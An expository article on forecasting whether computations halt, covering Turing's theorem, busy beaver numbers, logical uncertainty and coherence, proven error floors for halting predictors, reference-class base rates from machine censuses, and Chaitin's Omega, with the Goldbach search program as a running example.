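# Assigning calibrated probabilities to whether a computation will ever halt

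## What it means to give halting a probability

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, but people still have to guess. Someone whose search has been running for a month must decide whether to wait longer, and a mathematician who suspects that the search will never end must decide whether to spend a year trying to prove it. Both have to judge how likely the program is to halt. They can express that judgment as a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences about halting are unusual because whether a program halts is a mathematical fact, not a matter of chance.

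### Programs, steps and Turing's argument

A program here is a finite text in a fixed programming language, run without randomness on a machine with unlimited memory. Theorists usually work with the simplest version, the Turing machine, which has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of states that determines what the head does next. Each use of the table is one step, and a program halts if it reaches a stopping state after finitely many steps.

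The example from here on is a program that tests a conjecture Christian Goldbach raised with Leonhard Euler in 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

```
n = 4
while some prime p ≤ n/2 has n − p prime:
    n = n + 2
halt
```

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, moves on to 6 = 3 + 3, and so on. Each round ends because, for an even number n, the program only has to try the finitely many primes up to n/2. In practice, rounds end quickly. Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* that every even number from 4 to 10^13 can be written as a sum of two primes with the smaller no greater than 3,917. The program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

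Turing's argument, in the form textbooks now give it, supposes that a perfect halting tester, H, exists. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes and correctly reports whether p halts on x. H can then be used to build another program, D, which takes a program p as its input, runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now suppose D is run on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

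The theorem rules out one method that works for all programs. It leaves open whether somebody can settle the Goldbach program in particular.

### Running confirms halting, and only proof confirms the opposite

Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of running can show that it never halts, because a program still going after 10^18 steps may stop at the next one. Showing that it runs forever takes a proof that covers infinitely many steps at once.

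For any sound system of axioms whose proofs a machine can list, there are programs that run forever but that the system cannot prove run forever. If the system could prove this for every such program, we could test whether any program halts by running it while listing the system's proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never halts would appear. This procedure would be the tester H, which Turing ruled out.

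A proof can establish that a program runs forever, which running the program cannot do. One example is a variant of the Goldbach program that replaces "prime" with "number that has an odd count of prime factors", counting repeats, so that 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies as well as every prime. Any even number that stops this variant would also stop the original. Alexander Mangerel showed in 2024 that no sufficiently large even number stops the variant, provided the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved without that assumption that no even number above 2 stops the variant, so it runs forever, and that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof.

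### Three questions that sound alike

*Does the program halt within t steps?* Anyone can settle this by running it for t steps.

The question "Does it ever halt?" asks whether there is some time t by which the program has stopped. Logicians call a claim of this form Σ1, meaning a single "there exists" in front of a check that always finishes. The opposite claim, that the program is still running for every t, is Π1. Goldbach's conjecture is also Π1, even though it says that for every even number greater than 2 there exist two primes that add up to it. Those primes must be smaller than the number itself, so looking for them is a finite check.

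*Does it halt on every input?* The Goldbach program takes no input, but it can be changed to let the user choose the starting value of n. The new program halts on every input if and only if infinitely many even numbers violate the conjecture. A single exception at 10^30 would stop it for every starting value up to 10^30 but would not settle whether it halts for larger ones. A claim that every one of infinitely many searches succeeds is Π2, meaning it has the form "for every input there exists a t". Engineers who check software for endless loops usually want to answer this question.

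| Claim | Form | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within t steps | finite check | running t steps | running t steps |
| Ever halts | Σ1 | running long enough | a proof |
| Never halts | Π1 | a proof | running long enough |
| Halts on every input | Π2 | a proof covering all inputs | a proof that it runs forever on one input |

Each row needs its own credence. The credence that a program ever halts equals the credence that it halts within t steps plus the credence that it halts later, and running the program for t steps settles only the first term.

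### Busy beaver numbers

The second term would be zero if one knew a large enough t. For Turing machines of a given size, such a t exists. The table of a machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries, and each entry can hold any of 4(n + 1) instructions (which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state comes next or whether to stop). That makes (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines: 20,736 for n = 2 and about 6.3 × 10^13 for n = 5. Because the number of machines is finite, there is a longest runtime among those that halt when started on a blank tape. This runtime is the busy beaver number BB(n).

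Anyone who knew BB(n) could determine whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt, because BB(n) is the longest runtime of any n-state machine that does. BB(5), for example, is 47,176,870. No program computes BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n. Such a program would solve the general halting problem, since a machine's states can first write any input onto the tape.

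A 27-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Knowing BB(27) would therefore reduce the conjecture to a finite computation, though one far too long for anyone to run. The more useful consequence is that anyone who proves the value of BB(27) will also have to settle the conjecture.

### Where the Goldbach program stands

As of early December 2026, nobody knows whether the program halts. Llorente-Saguer reports that the peer-reviewed record is still the check by Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi of every even number up to 4 × 10^18, which shows that the program does not halt in its first 2 × 10^18 or so rounds. Llorente-Saguer's own code covers the first 10^13 in under an hour on one graphics card. The September 2026 version of that code fixes two concurrency bugs in the earlier one, and the whole range had to be run again, which is a reason for some caution about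 evidence from running programs.

A 2026 workshop list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes Goldbach's conjecture among problems "generally viewed to be out of reach of current methods". In November, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) claimed to have proved it in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*. Their argument is an induction on n, but its hypothesis concerns growth as n tends to infinity, so it has no content for any single n. Even a sound version of their theorem would cover only sufficiently large numbers.

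*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint posted on December 4, still treats Goldbach's conjecture as open. It also shows how a false alarm could arise. Karazoupis deliberately wrote a defective formal version of the conjecture in Lean, in which 3 and 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 up, and its proof passed all six of his checks. A checked proof settles the statement given to the checker, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the program.

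### Why ordinary probability theory gives no help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we don't. We might not know the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we could find out by looking at the coin. Or the computer might be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't had time to do the same. We could then settle the question by thinking, with no new observation of the world. This second kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, comes from having too little computation to work out what follows from facts we already have. Doubt about whether the Goldbach program halts is entirely of this kind.

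The standard rules of probability don't allow uncertainty about provable mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because the digit follows from arithmetic alone, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good recognized it as early as 1950.

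*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls a probability assignment coherent if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of a chosen theory and, when the theory proves two claims incompatible, gives "one or the other is true" the sum of their probabilities. A complete record of a finished computation is a proof that it halted with that output. So if the Goldbach program halts at step 10^40, a coherent reasoner must already assign probability 1 to its halting, even though no one has run it that far.

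The paper extends this requirement to "all true statements about the behavior of computations". Coherence does require this for computations that finish, though the requirement is impossible to meet. For computations that never finish, the paper's claim is too strong. If the Goldbach program runs forever and the theory can't prove it, coherence allows any credence in halting.

One way to remove the contradiction is to let the reasoner ignore an implication until someone has proved it. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967. But this rule doesn't determine what probability to assign before the proof arrives, which is the only time a forecast is useful. It allows a reasoner to hold any credence in halting until the program stops, then switch to 1.

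### What the number can mean

One way to interpret a probability of halting is as a price. Suppose a share pays $1 if the Goldbach program halts and nothing otherwise. If you would as readily buy the share as sell it at 3 cents, your credence in halting is 0.03. Garrabrant and colleagues build the theory in *Logical Induction* on this interpretation. It makes sense even for a fact that is already settled, because people can bet on anything they don't know.

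Real markets complicate this, though. The opposite share, which pays if the program runs forever, pays only when somebody proves that it does, which may never happen. Manifold's *How many of Landau's Problems are true?*, a play-money market on four old conjectures about primes, including Goldbach's, has this problem. A trader who asked about the closing date learned that it was arbitrary and would move. Tying up money indefinitely has a cost, so the market price of "runs forever" can be lower than the probability traders assign to it. The price that defines a credence is better thought of as the one you would accept if an infallible referee settled the bet immediately.

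The other reading is that the probability is a frequency within a class of similar questions. Without better information about the millionth digit of π, 10 percent is the sensible credence that it is a 7, because about one digit in ten is. The 10 percent describes the class, since the digit itself isn't random. For the Goldbach program, the class might be all programs that look for a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory, or only those that have already run for 10^18 rounds, and these two classes could have quite different halting rates.

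People do hold such credences, and some of the questions are eventually settled. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is also equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. In December 2024, 63 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined probability of 92 percent on *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, a question conditional on a resolution by 2100. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the result around 2035. Whether a program halts and when somebody will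 find out are separate questions, and here the forecasts were much better on the first.

### Calibrated and sharp

The Riemann forecast favored the correct answer, but one outcome can't show that 92 percent was a better probability than 70 or 99. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims given probability p are true.

Suppose that five of ten programs halt. Ann gives each program a credence of 0.5. She is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose which program to wait for. Ben gives 0.8 to five of the programs, of which four halt, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one halts. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts are sharper, meaning that they are closer to 0 or 1 and farther from the base rate of 0.5. Cleo uses the same two groups as Ben but gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Her forecasts are the sharpest,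 but they are miscalibrated because one of the five programs in each group does the opposite of what she predicted. Later evidence also can't change her credences, because Bayes' theorem never moves a credence away from 0 or 1.

Ten forecasts can illustrate the definitions but are far too few to test a forecaster. Even if Ben's probabilities were exactly right and the programs behaved like independent draws, he would see four halts in one group and one in the other only about one time in six. Scoring rules, which reward both calibration and sharpness, also need long records. Such records are hard to collect for halting because a program still running when the test ends has no known outcome unless someone proves that it will never stop.

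## What a halting forecast can and cannot achieve

A few lines of code can produce credences that are eventually right for every program. The rule is to assign halting a probability of 0 while the program is running and 1 once it halts. If the program never halts, the rule is right from the start. If it halts at step 10^40, the rule is wrong until that step and right from then on.

The rule is useless as a forecast because it gives 0 to every program that is still running, including those about to halt. It is therefore wrong about a halting program until the program halts, when a forecast is no longer needed. Nobody can tell from the output whether it has converged, either. The rule has given the Goldbach program a 0 through more than 10^18 rounds, and it would have done so whether or not there is a counterexample further on.

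Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, object that when a computer can only approach a probability in the limit, nothing guarantees that the current value is close at any given step, and "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast this with statistics, where some methods are also exactly right only with infinite data, but statisticians usually know how fast the error shrinks and so can judge a result from 1,000 observations. The rule above is slightly better because its value can only go up, which makes it a lower bound on the final value, though a lower bound of 0 carries no information.

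Convergence is too weak a standard, then. A more useful one is how often a forecaster is wrong across many programs.

### Every algorithm has an error floor

Any algorithm that predicts halting must fail on some programs, but it could still be right about nearly all of them. Whether it can be depends on the programming language, since in some languages nearly all programs halt or loop for trivial reasons. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) answer this question for a family of languages called optimal machines in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*.

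In this setting, a program is a string of 0s and 1s that takes no input, and a machine is an interpreter that runs such strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the machine, and a machine is optimal if switching to any other machine shortens these programs by at most a fixed number of bits. One way to build an optimal machine is to number all possible programming languages and have each program start with the number of its language, followed by its text in that language. The number is written with every bit doubled, then 01 to mark its end. This prefix has the same length for all programs in a given language.

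On this machine, Turing's argument applies to a fraction of all programs at once. Given a prediction algorithm A, one can design a language in which every program runs A on its own text and then does the opposite of what A predicts. If the prefix for this language has k bits, about one program in 2^k starts with it, and A fails on all of them. Giving no answer doesn't help, because Bienvenu and colleagues count a missing answer as an error.

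Their theorem is stronger and covers every optimal machine. For each algorithm, the error rate among programs of length at most n stays above some positive number once n is large enough. That number may depend on the algorithm, but there is also a single ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, every algorithm errs on at least a fraction ε of these programs, where the values of n may differ between algorithms.

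The proof depends on how hard it is to describe h(n), the number of programs of length at most n that halt. Anyone who knows n and h(n) can run all these programs in parallel until h(n) of them have halted. The rest never will, so this produces every string that a program of length at most n can output. The first string missing from the list has complexity greater than n, yet the procedure computes it from just n and h(n).

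Now suppose a program of n − d bits computes h(n) from n. Recording d takes about 2 log d more bits (with logarithms to base 2), and adding d to the program's length then gives n. The missing string therefore has a description of roughly n − d + 2 log d bits, which is less than n for large d, a contradiction. So describing h(n) takes at least n − c bits for some constant c, even for someone who already knows n.

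An algorithm with too few errors would give a shorter description. Suppose A errs on at most 2^(n − d) of the roughly 2^(n + 1) programs. Run A on all of them until at most 2^(n − d) have no answer yet, and count the answers of "halts". Missing answers and wrong answers can each throw the count off by at most 2^(n − d), so writing down the correction that turns the count into h(n) takes about n − d + 2 bits. Together with d and the text of A, this describes h(n), so

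n − c ≤ (n − d + 2) + 2 log d + (length of A) + constant.

The n cancels, and d − 2 log d is at most a constant. Therefore d cannot keep growing with n, and the error rate, about 2^(−d − 1), cannot shrink to 0.

The floor obtained this way is lower for longer algorithms. Bienvenu and colleagues get a common floor by using the length n, which is known without being part of the description. For every algorithm, there are infinitely many values of n whose binary digits begin with that algorithm's text, and at those lengths the description doesn't have to include the algorithm.

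Tossing coins does not remove the common floor, because the same proof works for a randomized algorithm, with the sum of its probabilities of answering "halts" in place of the count. However, Bienvenu and colleagues describe an algorithm that tosses coins to choose how many steps to run the programs in each range of lengths. With positive probability, some of these running times are long enough that the error rate comes arbitrarily close to 0 at infinitely many lengths, though nobody can tell which lengths those are. No deterministic algorithm can achieve such error rates.

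The theorem gives no value for ε, which depends on the machine and can be tiny. Any optimal machine can be modified by putting a 0 in front of each of its programs and making every string that starts with 1 halt immediately. The new machine is still optimal, because the programs have grown by only one bit, but half of its programs are now trivial. After 20 rounds of this, an algorithm that always answers "halts" is wrong about at most about one program in a million. The theorem rules out error rates that tend to zero as programs get longer, but it allows an error rate too small to matter.

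### Guessing can beat proving

A decider is a program that proves that some programs halt and that others never halt, and gives no answer on the rest. It is never wrong, but a forecaster can do better than running a good decider and assigning a probability of 0.5 when it gives no answer. Bienvenu and colleagues use an example that shows this in one of their proofs.

Suppose a program searches for a description shorter than 50 bits of a random 100-bit string x. It runs all programs shorter than 50 bits side by side and halts if one of them outputs x. There are fewer than 2^50 such programs, so the search succeeds for fewer than 2^50 of the 2^100 possible strings, or less than one in 10^15. Assigning a probability of almost 0 to the search halting is therefore sharp, and it is calibrated over random choices of x.

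A program can search for a description of a string that is less than half as long as the string. This search runs forever for nearly all strings, but a decider can prove that it does for only finitely many of them. If a decider could prove it for infinitely many, a short program could run the decider until it had done so for some string longer than 2m bits, and then output that string. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number m, which takes about log m bits. For large m, the program would therefore be a description of the string shorter than m bits, which the decider had proved does not exist.

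On the machine built from numbered languages, these searches make up a fixed share of all programs. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that, for all sufficiently large lengths, every decider leaves at least a fixed fraction of programs unanswered. An algorithm that is allowed to guess can do better at some lengths. For any error rate above 0, some algorithm achieves that rate or lower at infinitely many lengths.

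Such an algorithm uses a fixed number r, slightly below the highest level that the share of halting programs keeps returning to as program length grows. It looks for lengths at which more than a fraction r of programs halt, runs all programs of such a length until that many have halted, and predicts that the rest will run forever. It is wrong only about the few that halt later. Nobody can calculate the right r, so the proof shows that the algorithm exists without identifying it.

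### From predictions to credences

A credence of 0.8 isn't simply right or wrong, but the error floor applies to credences too. Score a credence q by its squared error, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Then turn the credence into a prediction by rounding: predict "halts" if q is at least 0.5 and "runs forever" otherwise. Whenever that prediction is wrong, q was at least 0.5 away from y, so the squared error was at least 0.25. Averaged over many programs, this gives

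mean squared error ≥ (error rate after rounding) / 4.

Rounding a computable forecaster's probabilities to 0 or 1 gives a prediction algorithm, so the rounded forecasts have an error rate of at least ε at infinitely many lengths. Wherever a rounded forecast is wrong, the original probability was off by at least 1/2, so the forecaster's mean squared error at those lengths is at least ε/4.

Ben gave 0.8 to five programs and 0.2 to five others, and one program in each group went against his forecast. His error rate after rounding is therefore 0.2. By the inequality, his mean squared error must be at least 0.05, and it is 0.16. Cleo, who gave 1 and 0 to the same two groups, has a mean squared error of 0.2, and Ann, who gave every program 0.5, has one of 0.25.

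For a calibrated forecaster, the mean squared error equals the average of q(1 − q), which is 0 only if every credence q is 0 or 1. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated despite the floor, but the floor limits how sharp its forecasts can be.

### No algorithm can track the base rate

Ann's method is to find what fraction of programs halt and assign every program that probability of halting. No algorithm can do this on an optimal machine, even though it looks like the safest way to be calibrated.

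Let h(n) be the number of programs of length at most n that halt, and ρ(n) the fraction that halt. Suppose an algorithm computes an estimate r(n) of ρ(n) for every n. If r(n) were within 2^(−d) of ρ(n), we could describe h(n) using r(n) and a correction of about n − d bits. Describing h(n) takes nearly n bits, so d cannot exceed some constant. For any such algorithm, the error is therefore at least some fixed positive amount at all but finitely many lengths.

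Bienvenu and colleagues use this result to show that ρ(n) has no limit as n grows. Let r(n) sweep back and forth between 0 and 1 in ever finer steps. If ρ(n) approached a limit, r(n) would pass close to that limit again and again, and each time it would also be close to ρ(n), which the result rules out.

Instead, ρ(n) keeps returning arbitrarily close to two or more values, its limit points. Each limit point is a random real, which means that its binary digits pass every randomness test an algorithm can carry out. They pass even if the algorithm can look up the answer to any halting question. An algorithm with access to those answers could calculate ρ(n) for any particular n, but it could not calculate any of the limit points to arbitrary precision.

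How much this matters in practice again depends on the machine. With 20 rounds of padding, ρ(n) never differs from 1 by more than about one in a million, so a forecaster who always assigns probability 1 is very nearly calibrated. If the padding strings looped instead of halting, the base rate would be close to 0, even though the original programs would behave exactly as before. A base rate over all programs can thus depend more on the language than on any property of the program being forecast.

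### Coherence and claims about every input

So far we have considered each credence separately. Forecasters also want their credences in related claims to be coherent. This requires every theorem to have probability 1. It also requires that, when two claims are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

A variant of Turing's argument shows that no program can calculate credences that meet these conditions. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent credence in any claim of the form "p outputs 0", to within 1/4. We could then build a program D that calculates the credence that D itself outputs 0, then outputs 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. D always finishes, and the record of its run proves what it output. Either output leads to a contradiction. If D outputs 0, the coherent credence is 1, so the calculated one is at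 least 3/4 and D outputs 1. If D outputs 1, the coherent credence is 0, so the calculated one is at most 1/4 and D outputs 0.

Computers can still approach coherent credences in the limit. Mercier and colleagues' method goes through all claims in order and accepts each one unless it contradicts the theory and the claims accepted so far, in which case it accepts the negation. Since a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find, a computer has to accept claims provisionally and backtrack when it finds one. Accepted claims get probability 1 and the rest get 0, and a weighted average of several such assignments gives values in between.

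One might also want these credences to learn from experience, so that the credence in halting falls to 0 if the program runs forever. A natural requirement, called the Gaifman condition after the logician Haim Gaifman, implies that the credence in halting later than step t shrinks to 0 as t grows. But if a program never halts, running it for t steps proves that it doesn't halt within t steps, so a coherent reasoner already gives halting within t steps a credence of 0, for every t. The reasoner's total credence in halting is therefore already 0, which means it has the correct answer for every program.

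The full Gaifman condition applies to all claims about numbers, not just to halting. Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent reasoner who satisfies it must give probability 1 to every true claim of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No algorithm can approach these probabilities even in the limit, because Alfred Tarski proved that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic.

A more modest requirement is that credences converge to 1 on every true Π1 claim, such as "this program never halts", but not necessarily on more complex true claims. The trivial rule from the start of this section meets this requirement for halting. At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback of meeting it coherently. According to MIRI's *New report*, a computable forecaster that meets the requirement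 and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 claims (claims of the kind "this program halts on every input").

Sawin and Demski don't need full coherence, only what Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, call "a very weak form" of it. The reconstruction below uses only one consequence of coherence, that the limiting credences in two incompatible claims add up to at most 1. It may differ from the original proof.

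For a forecaster that revises its credences in stages, we can build a program E that contains the forecaster and E's own text. Given a whole number k ≥ 1, E tracks the forecaster's credence in the claim "E halts on every input" and halts once that credence is below 1/k at some stage after the k-th.

E halts on every input. If it ran forever on some input k, the credence in "E halts on every input" would stay at 1/k or higher at every stage after the k-th. But "E runs forever on input k" would then be a true Π1 claim, so the forecaster's credence in it would converge to 1. Since the two claims are incompatible, the credence in "E halts on every input" would have to converge to 0, which is impossible if it stays at 1/k or higher.

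So E halts on every input, which means that for every k, the forecaster's credence that E does so falls below 1/k at some stage after stage k. The credence therefore converges to 0, and the forecaster ends up certain that E fails to halt on some input, although it halts on all of them.

E is an artificial program built around the forecaster it defeats. The argument gives no reason to expect the same failure on ordinary software that halts on every input. It does show that the requirements conflict, and Garrabrant and colleagues list which ones. A forecaster that a computer can approximate, and that is coherent even in the weak sense, cannot both converge to 1 on all true Π1 claims and keep its limiting credences away from 0 and 1 on claims that can't be proved or refuted. Their own algorithm, the logical inductor, does not converge to 1 on every true Π1 claim. If the Goldbach program runs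 forever but the inductor's theory cannot prove that it does, the inductor's credence in halting will stay above 0 however long the inductor runs.

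## Choosing a reference class and a starting number

No algorithm can compute the halting fraction for programs of every length, but people have counted it exactly for some small classes. A simple way to form a credence before running a program is to choose a class it belongs to, called its reference class, and use that class's halting fraction.

There are 20,736 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and 9,784 of them halt when started on a blank tape, according to Sloane, in *Number of n-state Turing machines which halt*. Someone who knows only that a machine is one of these should therefore give halting a credence of 9,784/20,736, or about 0.47.

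### A census of small machines

Such counts are possible because mathematicians know BB(n) for machines this small. BB(4) is 107, so Jonathan Lee ran all 25.6 billion 4-state machines for 107 steps and counted those that had stopped.

| States | Tables that halt | Share of all tables | Share of tables with a stop instruction | Share after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 50.0% | 66.7% | |
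| 2 | 9,784 | 47.2% | 58.8% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 7,571,840 | 45.1% | 54.9% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 11,140,566,368 | 43.5% | 52.3% | 29.1% |
| 5 | | | | 26.7% |

The last column comes from the proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870, which Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They start with an empty table and run the machine until it needs a missing entry. They count that machine as halting, then branch into every useful way of filling the entry. They keep only one of any set of machines that are mirror images or differ only in state names, and they leave entries that a machine never uses empty. This reduces tens of trillions of 5-state tables to 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt.

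The shares differ because the full count includes some behaviors many times. If a 2-state machine's first instruction is to stop, its other three entries can contain anything. A third of all the tables, 6,912, start this way, but Blanchard and colleagues' list represents them all with one machine.

Machlin and Stout (1990) use a third method in *The Complex Behavior of Simple Machines*. They also fill in entries only when the machine reaches them, but they divide the probability equally among the options at each branch and set no limit on the number of states. This gives a halting probability of 0.465 and a looping probability of 0.529, with about 0.007 unresolved.

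Each of these figures is right for a different way of choosing a machine. The figure from the full count applies if the machine's table was filled in by rolling dice, and the figure from the list without duplicates applies if the machine was drawn at random from that list. If we know how somebody picked the program, the reference class should match that method.

### One machine, several starting numbers

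Suppose somebody hands us this 2-state machine, which starts in state A:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, stop |

If the reference class is all 2-state machines, the credence that this machine halts is 0.47. Its table contains a stop instruction, which 4,096 of the 20,736 tables in the class lack. Machines without one can't halt, so excluding them raises the credence to 9,784/16,640, or 0.59.

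We can also look at the first instruction. If it stops the machine, the machine halts at once, and if it stays in A, the machine moves across blank tape forever. Here it leads to B, as it does in 6,912 tables. *Sum of the number of steps taken by all n-state Turing machines* (Moya Garcia, 2025) breaks down the halting machines by runtime, and 2,872 of them take more than one step. These must all be in this group, so the credence is 2,872/6,912, or 0.42. Excluding the tables in the group that have no stop instruction brings it back up to 0.59.

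Finally, the only stop instruction is in the last of the four entries. There are 4 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 1,024 tables like this whose first instruction leads to B. Working through the cases by hand shows that 240 of them halt, so the credence falls to 0.23.

The machine halts at step 6, the longest that any halting two-state machine can run. The narrowest class therefore gave the worst forecast for this machine, but it is still the better class to use. Across its 1,024 members, a credence of 0.23 has a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a credence of 0.47.

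### When almost every machine falls off the tape

A full count is infeasible for larger machines, but a proof can sometimes establish what the share tends to. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) did this in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* for machines whose tape has a left end. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it tries to move left from there, it falls off and the computation ends.

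One method is to run an n-state machine until it halts, falls off the end of its tape or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. In the first two cases, we then know whether the machine halts. The share of n-state machines settled this way tends to 1 as n grows.

The proof uses the fact that the head moves like a fair random walk for as long as the machine keeps entering new states. When a machine enters a state for the first time, its earlier steps don't restrict the instruction it follows there, and half of the possible instructions move the head left. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually reaches any given position with probability 1, so the head will fall off the end of the tape if the walk continues for long enough. If a machine has enough states, its head will usually fall off before the machine reuses a state.

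The method settles nearly all machines only when they have a very large number of states. The chance that a random walk is still on the tape after k steps is about 0.8/√k, and an n-state machine typically reuses a state after around √n steps. By this rough estimate, the method leaves about 8 percent of machines unsettled at 10,000 states and nearly 1 percent at 100 million.

Almost all of the settled machines fall off the tape, and very few halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count falling off as halting, so the share that halt tends to 0. They note that it would tend to 1 if falling off counted. A forecaster using this class would therefore start near 0 or near 1 depending on a definition that doesn't affect what the machines do.

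Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result", because the proof works for a reason that has little to do with how hard halting is to predict. His example is SpaciousC++, an invented version of C++ in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its characters are spaces, so almost all programs halt.

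The argument fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because the head has no end to fall off. The head's moves behave like independent coin tosses only until the machine reuses a state, since after that they may depend on instructions it has already followed. Hamkins and Miasnikov still show that a share (n/(n + 1))^(2n) of n-state machines have no stop instruction and so obviously run forever. This share tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 percent. Hamkins and Miasnikov ask whether some algorithm could decide halting for at least a majority of machines.

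*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) lists the two-sided case as unknown, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described it as open in 2015. It is less certain whether anyone has solved it since. Valmari does report that, for both kinds of tape, the unsettled share can't shrink exponentially fast, because adding unreachable states to a hard machine produces many larger machines that are just as hard.

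The machines in the census have two-sided tapes. The share that halts falls from 50 percent for one-state machines to 43.5 percent for four-state machines, but four data points are too few to tell how the trend continues.

### Chaitin's Omega

Gregory Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, covers programs of every length at once. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit until the program is complete. The language must be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so it is always clear when to stop tossing. A particular program p of |p| bits then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and the probability of getting a program that halts is

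Ω = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

*What Is . . . a Halting Probability?* (Calude and Chaitin, 2010) gives the first 40 bits of Ω for one natural choice of language, which put Ω at about 0.063. Ω depends on the language, and padding shifts it just as it shifts the base rate. If we add a 0 to the front of every program and make the single bit 1 a program that halts at once, Ω becomes 1/2 + 0.063/2, or about 0.53. If that program loops forever instead, Ω becomes about 0.03.

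If we knew the first N bits of Ω, we could determine whether any program of up to N bits halts. We would run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts. Eventually, the total would reach the number given by those N bits, which is less than 2^(−N) below Ω. If another program of at most N bits halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So any program of at most N bits that is still running at that point will run forever.

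Calude and Chaitin mention that the first 7,780 bits of the halting probability Ω would have been enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. They also explain that this is not a shortcut, because any program that computes the first N bits of Ω must be at least about N bits long. For large N, the answers therefore have to be supplied some other way.

Ω can be the right base rate for long files, even though it gives most of its weight to short programs and so looks like a poor starting credence for a long one. If the computer ignores everything after the end of a program, most long files are short programs followed by junk. A file of random bits starts with program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so the share of very long files that halt approaches Ω. Valmari uses this effect to show that, in languages that ignore trailing text, a table of answers for short programs can settle all but an arbitrarily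 small share of files when the programs take no input.

By contrast, programs of exactly N bits that halt make up a share of all 2^N N-bit strings that tends to 0 as N grows. This is because the shares for all N add up to Ω, which is less than 1.

### A simple computer on which long programs rarely halt

Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, studied random programs for a computer more like a real one. Their T7 machine has seven instructions: an addition, an unconditional jump, a conditional branch and four kinds of copying. Their mathematical model, summarized in *GP Theory and its Applications*, gives a halting probability of order 1/√L for programs of L instructions. Halting programs execute about √L instructions on average, and experiments agreed with the model. Calude and Stay (2008) cite the halting probability estimate as N^(−1/2).

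A rough argument could explain the square root, if programs halt by reaching their last instruction. In a program of L instructions, random jumps make each step land on a more or less random instruction. After about √L steps, the program is likely to return to an instruction it has already executed, and it then usually gets stuck in a loop. Each step before that has about a 1/L chance of reaching the end, so the chance of halting is about √L × 1/L = 1/√L.

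If the constant in front is close to 1, about one in 100 programs of 10,000 instructions halts, and about one in 1,000 programs of a million instructions. A forecaster who used the 43.5 percent from 4-state Turing machines would be badly miscalibrated on these programs, even though both kinds of machine can carry out any computation, given enough memory.

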